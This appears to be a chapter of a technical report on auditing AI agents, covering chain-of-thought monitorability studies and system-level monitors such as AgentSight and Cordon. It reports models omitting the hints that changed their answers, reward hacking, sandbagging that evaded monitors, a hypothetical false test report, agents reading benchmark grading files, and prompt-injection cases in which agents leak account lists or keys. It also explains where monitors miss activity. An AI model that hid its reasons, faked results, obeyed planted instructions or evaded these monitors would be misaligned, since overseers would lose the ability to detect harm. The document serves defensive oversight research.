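Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested whether models mention the things that change their answers. The researchers asked a model a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint pointing to one option. When the model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The Anthropic researchers also trained models in settings where exploiting a hint earned a reward. The models used the hints more, but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

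Young repeated the hint test on 12 newer or comparable models with downloadable weights, whose full reasoning is available. The study used 498 questions and the same six categories of hint, all pointing to wrong answers. One category, which only reordered the options, changed too few answers to be useful. The other five changed 10,276 answers:

| Hint | What the prompt contained | Influence acknowledged |
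|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Metadata | An answer key in the question's data tags | 69.9% |
| Grader | The automated grading system expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Unethical information | Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

Overall, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had little relation to model size.

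These rates are higher than Anthropic's, but the two studies aren't directly comparable. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints in 39% of cases in Anthropic's study and 74.8% in Young's. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. The definition matters a great deal. Young's main judge, Claude Sonnet 4, assessed whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method counted any matching keyword as acknowledgement and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of models. For the professor hint, the main judge found acknowledgement in 53.9% of cases and the second method in 97.3%. Much of the reasoning evidently mentioned the professor without presenting the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer.

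Young also ran each version of a question only once, so some answers may have changed for reasons other than the hint. A model that didn't mention the hint in those cases left nothing out, which would make the true disclosure rate somewhat higher than the measured one.

Most of these disclosures disappear when the reasoning is withheld. In a rougher keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero, so a trace containing only its answers would have held no acknowledgement of the hint.

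These percentages come from exam questions with planted hints, which are too different from loan decisions for any of the figures to apply to the lender's agent. Disclosure varied from hint to hint, which suggests that an operator would need to measure it for the particular influence its rule forbids.

### What reasoning adds for a reviewer

Guan and colleagues at OpenAI ask the more practical question of whether a monitor that reads the reasoning can correctly predict something about the agent's behaviour. They call this monitorability. It can be high even if the reasoning is incomplete, as in the multiplication example. They consider complete faithfulness an unnecessarily strict standard that may be impossible to measure.

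OpenAI's tests fall into three groups. Intervention tests change an input and check whether a monitor can find evidence of its influence. Process tests check whether the monitor can determine how the model reached a correct answer. Outcome tests check whether it can identify a property of the result, such as whether the agent cheated on a coding task that it could not complete honestly. In each group, OpenAI compares monitors that read only the reasoning, only the actions, or everything.

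Seeing an agent's reasoning sometimes helps when its actions are visible but hard to interpret. Fu, Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study by OpenAI researchers on reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies a test without doing the intended work. Monitors detected it more effectively when they had access to the reasoning than when they saw only actions and outputs. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) defines a related measure, which is how much more accurate the best possible monitor is with the reasoning than with the prompt alone. The two loan runs have identical prompts and actions, so a monitor cannot tell them apart without the reasoning.

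Measuring how well a monitor detects forbidden reasons is harder than it looks, because nobody knows which outcomes had a forbidden cause. In the paired loan test, suppose a monitor reads the reasoning behind the Norwegian refusals and flags a share T of them. Let *r* be the share it flags among the refusals that nationality caused. Fu, Li and colleagues prove that

max(0, (T + R − 1) / R) ≤ *r* ≤ min(1, T / R)

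With refusal rates of 60% and 40%, R is one third. If the monitor flags half the refusals, *r* could be anywhere from 0 to 100%, because the flagged half might include every refusal caused by nationality or only refusals that would have happened anyway. If the agent refused only 10% of British applicants, R would be five sixths and *r* would lie between 40% and 60%. A monitor's detection rate is therefore informative only when the forbidden factor explains most of the outcomes.

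OpenAI's original measure used the upper limit, which can overstate the monitor's performance. OpenAI's researchers independently derived equivalent limits in October 2026. Fu, Li and colleagues also trained models to describe how their inputs affected them, and scores generally improved on both limits. On some tasks, however, the results still depended on which limit was used. For one small model, the score based on the upper limit rose by 12 points after training, while the score based on the lower limit fell by 6.

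Newer models don't necessarily write more informative reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's reasoning was less likely to contain incriminating information than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When researchers told Astra to avoid detection, it could deliberately underperform without the monitors noticing. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, monitorability fell even for monitors with the full context. OpenAI's findings come largely from tests in which researchers instructed the model to evade monitoring, and its other tests found that Astra violated security restrictions less often than Sol. Still, an operator can't assume that one model's disclosure rate will hold for its successor.

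### Evidence from a mention and from silence

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, argues that when AI models reason in human language, people have an unusual opportunity to look for intent to misbehave. Anthropic had earlier been more pessimistic about visible reasoning. It reported that models very often act on factors they don't discuss, and concluded that monitoring their thoughts could not support strong arguments about safety.

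Both can be right because a mention of a forbidden reason is much stronger evidence than silence. Suppose nationality caused 20 of every 100 refusals, and the reasoning mentions nationality in 70% of those cases and in no others. An auditor who reads all 100 texts finds 14 violations. Of the 86 refusals without a mention, 6 (7%) are also violations, so the auditor has found most of the violations but can't establish from the text that any particular one of the 86 was compliant. If the disclosure rate were 25%, the auditor would find only 5 violations, and 15 of the remaining 95 refusals (16%) would be violations.

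A mention of the applicant's nationality isn't conclusive either, because the model may list it along with everything else on the form and then decide based on the payments. Researchers have tested whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by cutting the reasoning short or inserting mistakes and checking whether the answer changes. An auditor could test run D similarly by deleting the sentence about nationality and measuring how often the model still refuses. This requires control over the model's reasoning text, which operators have with downloadable models but not with the hosted ones in the table.

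A mention in the reasoning can establish more when a rule depends on what the agent knew. If the reasoning behind the false test report includes "two tests failed, but I will say they all passed", the model had noticed the failures before it wrote the report. If the reasoning doesn't mention the failures, the auditor still can't tell whether the model overlooked them or noticed them and left them out.

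### Sealed reasoning, audited access and activations

The providers object to giving the reasoning to every developer. They could instead keep the full text sealed and open it only for an investigation. Part of this arrangement already exists. Anthropic's encrypted block contains the full reasoning, and its servers decrypt the block when a conversation continues. They also use it to verify that a Claude model produced the reasoning. An operator who saves these blocks with the trace has a sealed copy, but an auditor can read it only if Anthropic keeps the key and agrees to decrypt it.

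Saving the blocks matters most for customers who have asked a provider to retain no data. OpenAI returns encrypted reasoning to these customers by default so that they can send it back with the next request. If a customer deletes it, there may be no other copy.

A sealed copy of the model's full reasoning could prove what the model wrote before a particular act, and a hash recorded during the run would show that nobody had changed the text since. The copy would supply reasoning that was withheld or summarised, but it couldn't prove that the text describes the real cause of the act or recover anything the model never wrote.

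Someone other than the provider also needs access to the reasoning, because the provider has an interest in the result and its own checks may not cover the operator's rule. OpenAI monitors all tool-using sessions with Astra for misaligned behaviour, but a lender can't assume this would detect nationality discrimination. Under audited access, an independent examiner could read the sealed reasoning for a set of refusals and report how many mention nationality, without passing the text to the lender. The examiner should choose the cases from the lender's own trace, since a provider that chose them could leave some out. If the examiner could also rerun the applications with a different nationality, they could use the limits derived by Fu, Li and colleagues to work out how much the reasoning had left out.

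Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text, including computation that never becomes words. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that, after the release, OpenAI named activation monitoring as a possible addition to reading Astra's reasoning. A common method is to train a small classifier, called a probe, to recognise a particular piece of information in the activations. Young cites work that used probes to look for information about whether an answer was correct when the chain of thought didn't contain it.

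A probe would be of limited use for the loan runs. The model read the word "Norwegian" in both, so a probe for nationality would probably respond in both. To show that the model used the information, an investigator would have to run another paired test inside the model, suppressing the information in the activations and checking whether the refusal changed. A probe may be more useful for the false test report, where the question is whether the model had registered the failure. If a reliable probe indicated "tests failed" while the model was writing that they had passed, a simple oversight would be unlikely. The strength of that evidence depends on the probe's error rate on similar cases where the answer is known.

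Activations are too large to store routinely. A model with 80 layers and 8,000 numbers per layer, at two bytes each, produces 1.28 MB for every token (a fragment of a word). A run of 10,000 tokens would take 12.8 GB, while its text takes about 40 KB. But a provider can recompute the activations later, with only small rounding differences, if it keeps the complete text, including the hidden reasoning, and the exact version of the model. It then has to preserve old models for as long as investigators might need them.

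For some rules, the operator can avoid the question of motive by controlling what the agent receives or writes. If the lender removes nationality from the application before the agent reads it, the trace can prove that the agent never received that field. A name or place of birth may still reveal it, so the lender would have to remove those too or test whether changing them alters the decision. The harness could also copy the number of failed tests directly into the report, so the agent can't misstate it. This approach doesn't work for sandbagging, because an operator can't specify in advance how well an agent would do if it tried.

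## AgentSight and Cordon: recording effects that tool calls omit

It is easier to record what a script did than why a model acted, because a program must send a request to the operating system to open a file, start another program or use the network. Recording these requests can supply the facts missing from the report.py trace, and AgentSight records them as they happen. Cordon holds back an agent's changes until it has checked the whole task.

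### Watching the operating system and the model's traffic

Programs send these requests, called system calls, to the kernel, the core of the operating system. A Linux feature named eBPF lets an administrator attach small programs to chosen points in the kernel. The kernel runs the attached program whenever an event reaches that point, such as when a process opens a file. As Cui, Gu and colleagues explain in *Agent-Warden* (2026), the kernel analyses each program before loading it and rejects it unless it can establish that the program will finish and use memory safely.

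*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses eBPF to observe an agent without changing its code. Some probes record when a process starts, opens a file or connects to a host. Others attach to the functions that encrypt and decrypt network traffic in libraries such as OpenSSL, and copy the agent's request before encryption and the model's reply after decryption. A filter in the kernel discards events from processes that the agent did not start, directly or indirectly.

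This gives AgentSight two records without a common identifier. One contains the model's request to run `report.py`, and the other contains a numbered process that opened some files. To link them, AgentSight traces the process back through its parents to the agent, checks whether the process acted soon enough after the model's reply (the limit is 100 to 500 milliseconds), and searches the system calls for file names, web addresses or commands from the reply. If the agent's process started Python 40 milliseconds after the reply, with `report.py` on the command line, all three checks link the process to the request. A second language model then reads the combined record and judges whether the events fit the task.

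Zheng and colleagues tested AgentSight on an agent that had to download and build a C project. The project's README sent the agent to a web page with hidden instructions, and the agent read `/etc/passwd`, a list of the machine's user accounts, and sent it to an outside server. AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37, which covered the attack from the agent's first visit to the page through the upload. The second model concluded with high confidence that this was an attack. Because the test used a single planted attack, it doesn't show how often AgentSight misses attacks or raises false alarms.

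### Telling run A from run B

With this instrumentation, the operator can add four relations to the schema for report.py:

```
Spawned(call, process)
Child(process, process)
FileRead(process, path)
NetworkSend(process, host)
```

Suppose the altered script uploads the customer file by starting `curl`, a common program for transferring data. Run B then adds five facts to the original seven:

```
Spawned(c1, p1).
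FileRead(p1, "figures.csv").
Child(p1, p2).
FileRead(p2, "customers.csv").
NetworkSend(p2, "files.example.net").
```

Run A adds only the first two of these. The following rules separate the runs:

```
RanIn(C, P) :- Spawned(C, P).
RanIn(C, Q) :- RanIn(C, P), Child(P, Q).
Flag(C)     :- RanIn(C, P), FileRead(P, "customers.csv"),
               RanIn(C, Q), NetworkSend(Q, H), Outside(H).
```

`Outside` covers hosts that don't belong to the company. In run B, the engine derives `RanIn(c1, p1)`, follows the `Child` fact to `RanIn(c1, p2)`, and then derives `Flag(c1)`. Run A has no `NetworkSend` fact, so the engine derives no flag. The rule uses separate variables for the process that read the file and the process that contacted the host, because a script can read a file in one process and pass the contents to another.

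The rule detects that both events happened during one tool call, but not whether the upload contained the customer data. A script that counts the customers and then checks a website for software updates would also trigger it. AgentSight's probes cover opening a file and connecting to a host, so `FileRead` means only that a file was opened, and `NetworkSend` means only that a connection was made.

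Some rules need only one of these facts. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes a script that uploads the user's private login keys and then does its advertised job. The agent's trace contains one successful tool call, while the system calls show `curl` opening a key and connecting to an unknown host. The monitor raises an alert for each of these actions. The company's rule has to combine the file access with the connection, because reports may legitimately use `customers.csv`.

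### Linking a call to the wrong process

These rules depend on `Spawned(c1, p1)`, which a monitor like AgentSight has to infer. Suppose a harness runs two agents, and both run `python report.py` in different folders, 50 milliseconds apart. Only one folder contains the altered script. Both processes descend from the harness, start within the time window and match the command. If the monitor pairs each call with the wrong process, the engine flags the harmless call and misses the violation.

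*ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) leaves out the link in such cases. It searches for matching processes for up to three seconds after a call, and records a link only if it finds exactly one match. In tests with several matches, it made no link, while a version that chose the process closest in time made false links. An operator could treat a missing link as an unknown verdict.

This caution doesn't help if the monitor never recorded the right process. When Wong and Chen removed the true process from the record and left one other that matched, their system could link the call to the wrong one. The portable version of ExecWeave can miss processes because it checks what is running only at intervals. It detected 18 of 30 processes that lasted about 16 milliseconds when it checked every 20 milliseconds, and none when it checked every 500 milliseconds. An eBPF probe runs at each event, so it doesn't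 miss processes for this reason.

The harness could make the link exact by logging the script's process number and start time when it starts the script. It needs the start time because operating systems reuse process numbers. The extra logging takes very little storage, but someone has to modify each harness, which AgentSight's design avoids.

Delayed effects are harder to link to the model interaction that caused them. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that writes a malicious script and schedules it to run every hour. The computer's scheduler starts the script later, so the new process doesn't descend from the agent and starts far outside AgentSight's time window. AgentLoupe labels each file the agent writes with the model interaction that led to it, and any process that opens or runs the file inherits the label. In a test, it traced the scheduled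 script's network connection back to the request that created the script. Bao and colleagues argue from AgentSight's design that it would miss this attack, but leave a direct comparison for future work.

Labels can also spread too far or disappear. Bao and colleagues haven't measured how often AgentLoupe creates false links or misses real ones. Agent-Warden, which tracks influence through files in a similar way, passes a finished process's label to its parent even if the parent never used the output. Cui and colleagues also note that Agent-Warden's file labels are lost on restart and that the kernel may discard them when memory runs low.

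### Overhead and larger tests

Zheng and colleagues measured AgentSight's overhead with Claude Code on three tasks, running each task three times with the monitor and three times without it:

| Task | Without AgentSight | With AgentSight | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
| Writing code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
| Compiling a repository | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |

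Bao and colleagues later measured overheads of 4.5%, 2.5% and 1.7% on similar tasks, with five runs each. The overhead is evidently small, but neither test is large enough to measure it precisely, because an agent's running time varies from run to run. Bühler and colleagues ran 12 tasks ten times with their monitoring tools and ten times without. The median time was lower with monitoring in eight of the 12, although monitoring can't speed an agent up. They estimated that confirming the differences they observed would take 30 to 18,200 runs per condition, depending on the task.

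Agents spend much of their time waiting for the model, which makes the slowdown from monitoring look small. Wong and Chen tested their portable monitor on programs that only handled files and started processes, and it increased the median running time by 62% to 409%.

AgentSpy also provides a larger test of detection. It runs an agent in an isolated virtual machine and records the system calls and network traffic of every process the agent starts. Bühler and colleagues ran each of five tasks five times with a skill instruction to run a malicious script and five times without that instruction. The agent carried out the harmful action in 18 of the 25 attacked runs, and AgentSpy detected 14 of these. It raised no false alarms in the other 32 runs.

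All four misses involved the same attack, in which the script added an attacker's server to the project's Git settings as a place to send code. The agent never sent any code there, and changes inside the project folder were allowed, so none of the rules matched. An operator could catch this attack with a rule against adding Git destinations.

Bühler and colleagues also used AgentSpy on 77 ordinary tasks with three models, running each combination three times. In 88 combinations of task and model, the agent passed the task's tests every time. Two of the researchers reviewed the system-level records for these and found that the agent had read the benchmark's grading files in six combinations and had run the supplied solution in two. They didn't measure how many of these cases were also visible in the agent's trace.

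An operator can use the same kernel events to stop a violation. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a later system from some of AgentSight's developers, labels processes according to what they have read and can block a system call before it takes effect. In run B, ActPlane could label `curl` when it opened `customers.csv` and then refuse its connection to an outside host. ActPlane detected violations in 77.2% of 114 test runs that contained them, while three monitors that checked prompts or tool calls detected them in 34% to 40%. Most of the difference came from violations inside scripts. ActPlane added 1.9% to the running time of replayed agent sessions with 32 rules loaded, and up to 8.4% when compiling the Linux kernel with 100 rules loaded.

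### How Cordon stages changes and messages

ActPlane has to decide about each system call as it occurs, whereas Cordon can wait until the agent has finished the task because it keeps the task's effects provisional. This approach is based on database transactions, in which a group of changes either takes effect together or not at all.

In the prepare phase, Cordon intercepts each tool call. It applies file changes to a shadow copy and puts outgoing messages and requests in an outbox. When the agent reads a file it has changed, it receives the shadow version, so it can continue as if the change were real. Cordon also records which earlier results each action used.

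Suppose an agent investigating a website failure reads logs that contain a secret access key, summarises them and writes a Slack message based on the summary. Each call looks reasonable on its own. In the validate phase, Cordon checks the whole chain from the logs to the message, along with the changed files and the agent's permissions. The rule applies even if the message doesn't contain the key, because Cordon treats the summary as derived from a secret.

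If the task passes, Cordon commits it by copying the approved changes into the real workspace and releasing the approved messages. Otherwise, it aborts the task, discards the shadow copy and cancels the messages. It can also hold an action until a person approves it. Cordon can't withdraw a message after release, so it keeps a record of what it sent, which helps it avoid sending duplicates after a crash.

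Cordon runs a script in a temporary copy of the workspace and lists the files it created, changed or deleted. In one test, a routine-looking helper command added data to a file that controls remote logins. The tool request didn't mention that file, but the change appeared in Cordon's list, and Cordon blocked it.

Cordon would block the upload in run B of `report.py`, because by default it runs commands without network access. If the operator had declared that `run_script` needs the network, Cordon would send the traffic through a proxy that allows only listed hosts and logs the requests. The list of changed files wouldn't show that the script had read `customers.csv`, because reading a file doesn't change it.

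### The 45 workflows

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows. Without protection, the agent completed the harmful action in all of them. Cordon stopped all 45 before commit. Adapters based on existing defences, such as tool permissions, sandboxes and output filters, stopped 14, detected five only after the harm and missed 26.

Chen and colleagues designed the workflows themselves by combining nine categories of existing defence with five kinds of risk. Some of the risks, such as sending out data derived from a secret, depend on several steps, which is what Cordon is built to check. The researchers also wrote the adapters, so the result of 14 doesn't measure how the original products perform. They appear to have tested each workflow against only the adapter for its own category, so the test doesn't show what several defences would have caught together.

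All 45 workflows were risky, so they can't show how often Cordon would stop similar but harmless work. Chen and colleagues tested ordinary tasks separately. On part of τ-bench, the agent's success rate was 90.0% with Cordon and 87.5% without it. On part of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, it was 100% with or without Cordon.

Cordon can lengthen or shorten a workflow, depending on whether a reviewer approves the risky actions. Workflows took 25.6 seconds on average without Cordon. With Cordon, they took 31.4 seconds, including the wait for approval, when the reviewer approved every risky action. When the reviewer rejected them, the average fell to 23.6 seconds because the agent stopped earlier. Copying the workspace also takes longer for larger projects.

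### Effects that bypass staging

Cordon can stage an effect only if it controls the tool that produces it. It rejects or records calls to tools that can't describe their effects, but a tool's description may be incomplete. A plugin described as a calendar reader might also send data out through its own connection. Traffic that a script sends through Cordon's proxy also seems to leave while the script runs instead of waiting in the outbox. Some requests can't wait. If an agent needs an airline's confirmation number to finish its task, it has to book the flight before the final check.

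To save time, Cordon leaves some busy folders out of its list of changes, including `.git`, which holds a project's Git settings. The list would therefore omit the change that AgentSpy's rules missed, although that change would probably remain in the temporary copy and never reach the real project. The list would also omit a file that a script creates and deletes before Cordon makes the list, as in the RAS-Eval examples.

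Operating-system monitors also miss some activity. Linux programs can read a file by mapping it into memory, or submit batches of requests through the `io_uring` interface. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that Agent-Warden detects neither. An operator therefore needs to know which system calls a monitor covers before treating the absence of `FileRead` facts as proof that a script read nothing.

A filesystem can stage changes from any program that writes through it, without relying on tool descriptions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) presents one that keeps an agent's changes provisional until the user accepts them and shows the agent what each command changed. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agent noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes looked consistent with the task, but the user could still reject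 them. The filesystem can also ask permission before a program reads a sensitive file, but it doesn't control network traffic or other services.

### Transformed data and other people's changes

The rule would still flag the call in run B if report.py encrypted `customers.csv` before uploading it, because the `FileRead` and `NetworkSend` facts would be the same. But if the company also sent reports to an outside accountant, the operator would need to know whether an encrypted upload contained only the monthly figures or the customer file as well, and these facts can't establish that.

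Cordon's links between results have a similar limit. They can show that a summary came from `customers.csv`, but not whether the summary still reveals anything about a customer. A table of average spending by city, for example, could reveal one person's spending if they are the only customer in their city.

AgentSight's filter would also exclude the edit to report.py before run B, unless the person made it through the monitored agent. Cordon would copy the altered script into its temporary folder as part of the starting state. Hashing the script at the start of each run would show that it had changed, but identifying who changed it would require a record of writes by every user and program on the machine. AgentLoupe can help when another agent made the change. In one of its tests, an agent planted a command in an instruction file, an agent in a later session obeyed it, and the label on the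 file linked the two sessions.

### Before-and-after records from a tool provider

When a tool runs on someone else's server, AgentSight can observe the connection and Cordon can record the request, but neither can observe what the server changed. The provider has to supply that information. *Contract2Tool* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) uses a suitable record, which contains the state before and after a call, the tool, its arguments, its output and whether the call succeeded.

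Babu and Iyer collected these records to work out what each tool requires and produces, so that a harness could offer an agent the right tool at each step. Documentation alone misled several models about a calendar search. They concluded that it produces a list of events, but the next tool needed the identifier of a particular event, and the before-and-after records showed that the search had produced that identifier. The harness offered the correct tool in all 283 steps when it used requirements learned from the records, compared with 84.1% of them when it used requirements learned from documentation.

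The same kind of record could expose the hidden copies sent by the `postmark-mcp` package. Suppose an agent uses the package to email one person, and the email service supplies these facts:

```
StateBefore(c2, deliveries, 14).
StateAfter(c2, deliveries, 16).
```

The email service made two deliveries, although the agent asked for one. A colleague might have sent the other email at the same moment, so the service should also attach the call's identifier to each delivery that call caused. The record has to come from the email service because the malicious package could supply false numbers.

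A provider also decides which parts of the state to include in the record. If the record contains the number of deliveries but not the forwarding settings, it won't reveal a new rule that forwards all future mail to an attacker. Babu and Iyer used 100 made-up tools with simulated results, so their study doesn't show whether real providers would supply complete or accurate records.

### Volume, privacy and trust in the recorder

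| | AgentSight | Cordon | Provider's state records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | Grows with the number of system events | Grows with the workspace and the changes to it | One record per call |
| Sensitive content | Prompts, replies, file paths and hosts | Changed files and outgoing messages | Account data before and after the call |
| Trust required | The kernel and the machine's administrators | Cordon's software and the tool descriptions | The provider |

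System-level records can grow quickly. In Wong and Chen's longest test, a program that handled files for under seven seconds produced 12.4 MiB of records, a rate of more than 6 GiB an hour. The operator can reduce the volume by keeping only the record of the first time each process opened each file. The report.py rules would still work, but the operator could no longer tell whether a process reopened the customer file later in the run.

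AgentSight's copies of the model traffic raise the greatest privacy concern. They contain the prompts, replies and tool results that standard telemetry omits by default, and they may include the agent's key for accessing the model. If the harness logs process numbers, checking the report.py rules requires only those numbers, file paths and host names, though a path such as `redundancies/dana.docx` can be sensitive too.

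An agent with ordinary user rights can't normally switch off a monitor in the kernel, but an agent or attacker with administrator rights may be able to. Cui and colleagues assume that the kernel and the program that loads their monitor are trustworthy. Wong and Chen point out that storing hashes beside the records offers little protection if an attacker can change both. Sending each record to another machine as it arrives protects the records already sent, but an attacker could still stop new ones.

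AgentSight's second language model is another weak point, because the traffic it reads can include the attacker's text. Bühler and colleagues warn that such text can mislead a model that judges a run. The Datalog rules for report.py don't have this problem, because they compare only identifiers, paths and host names.
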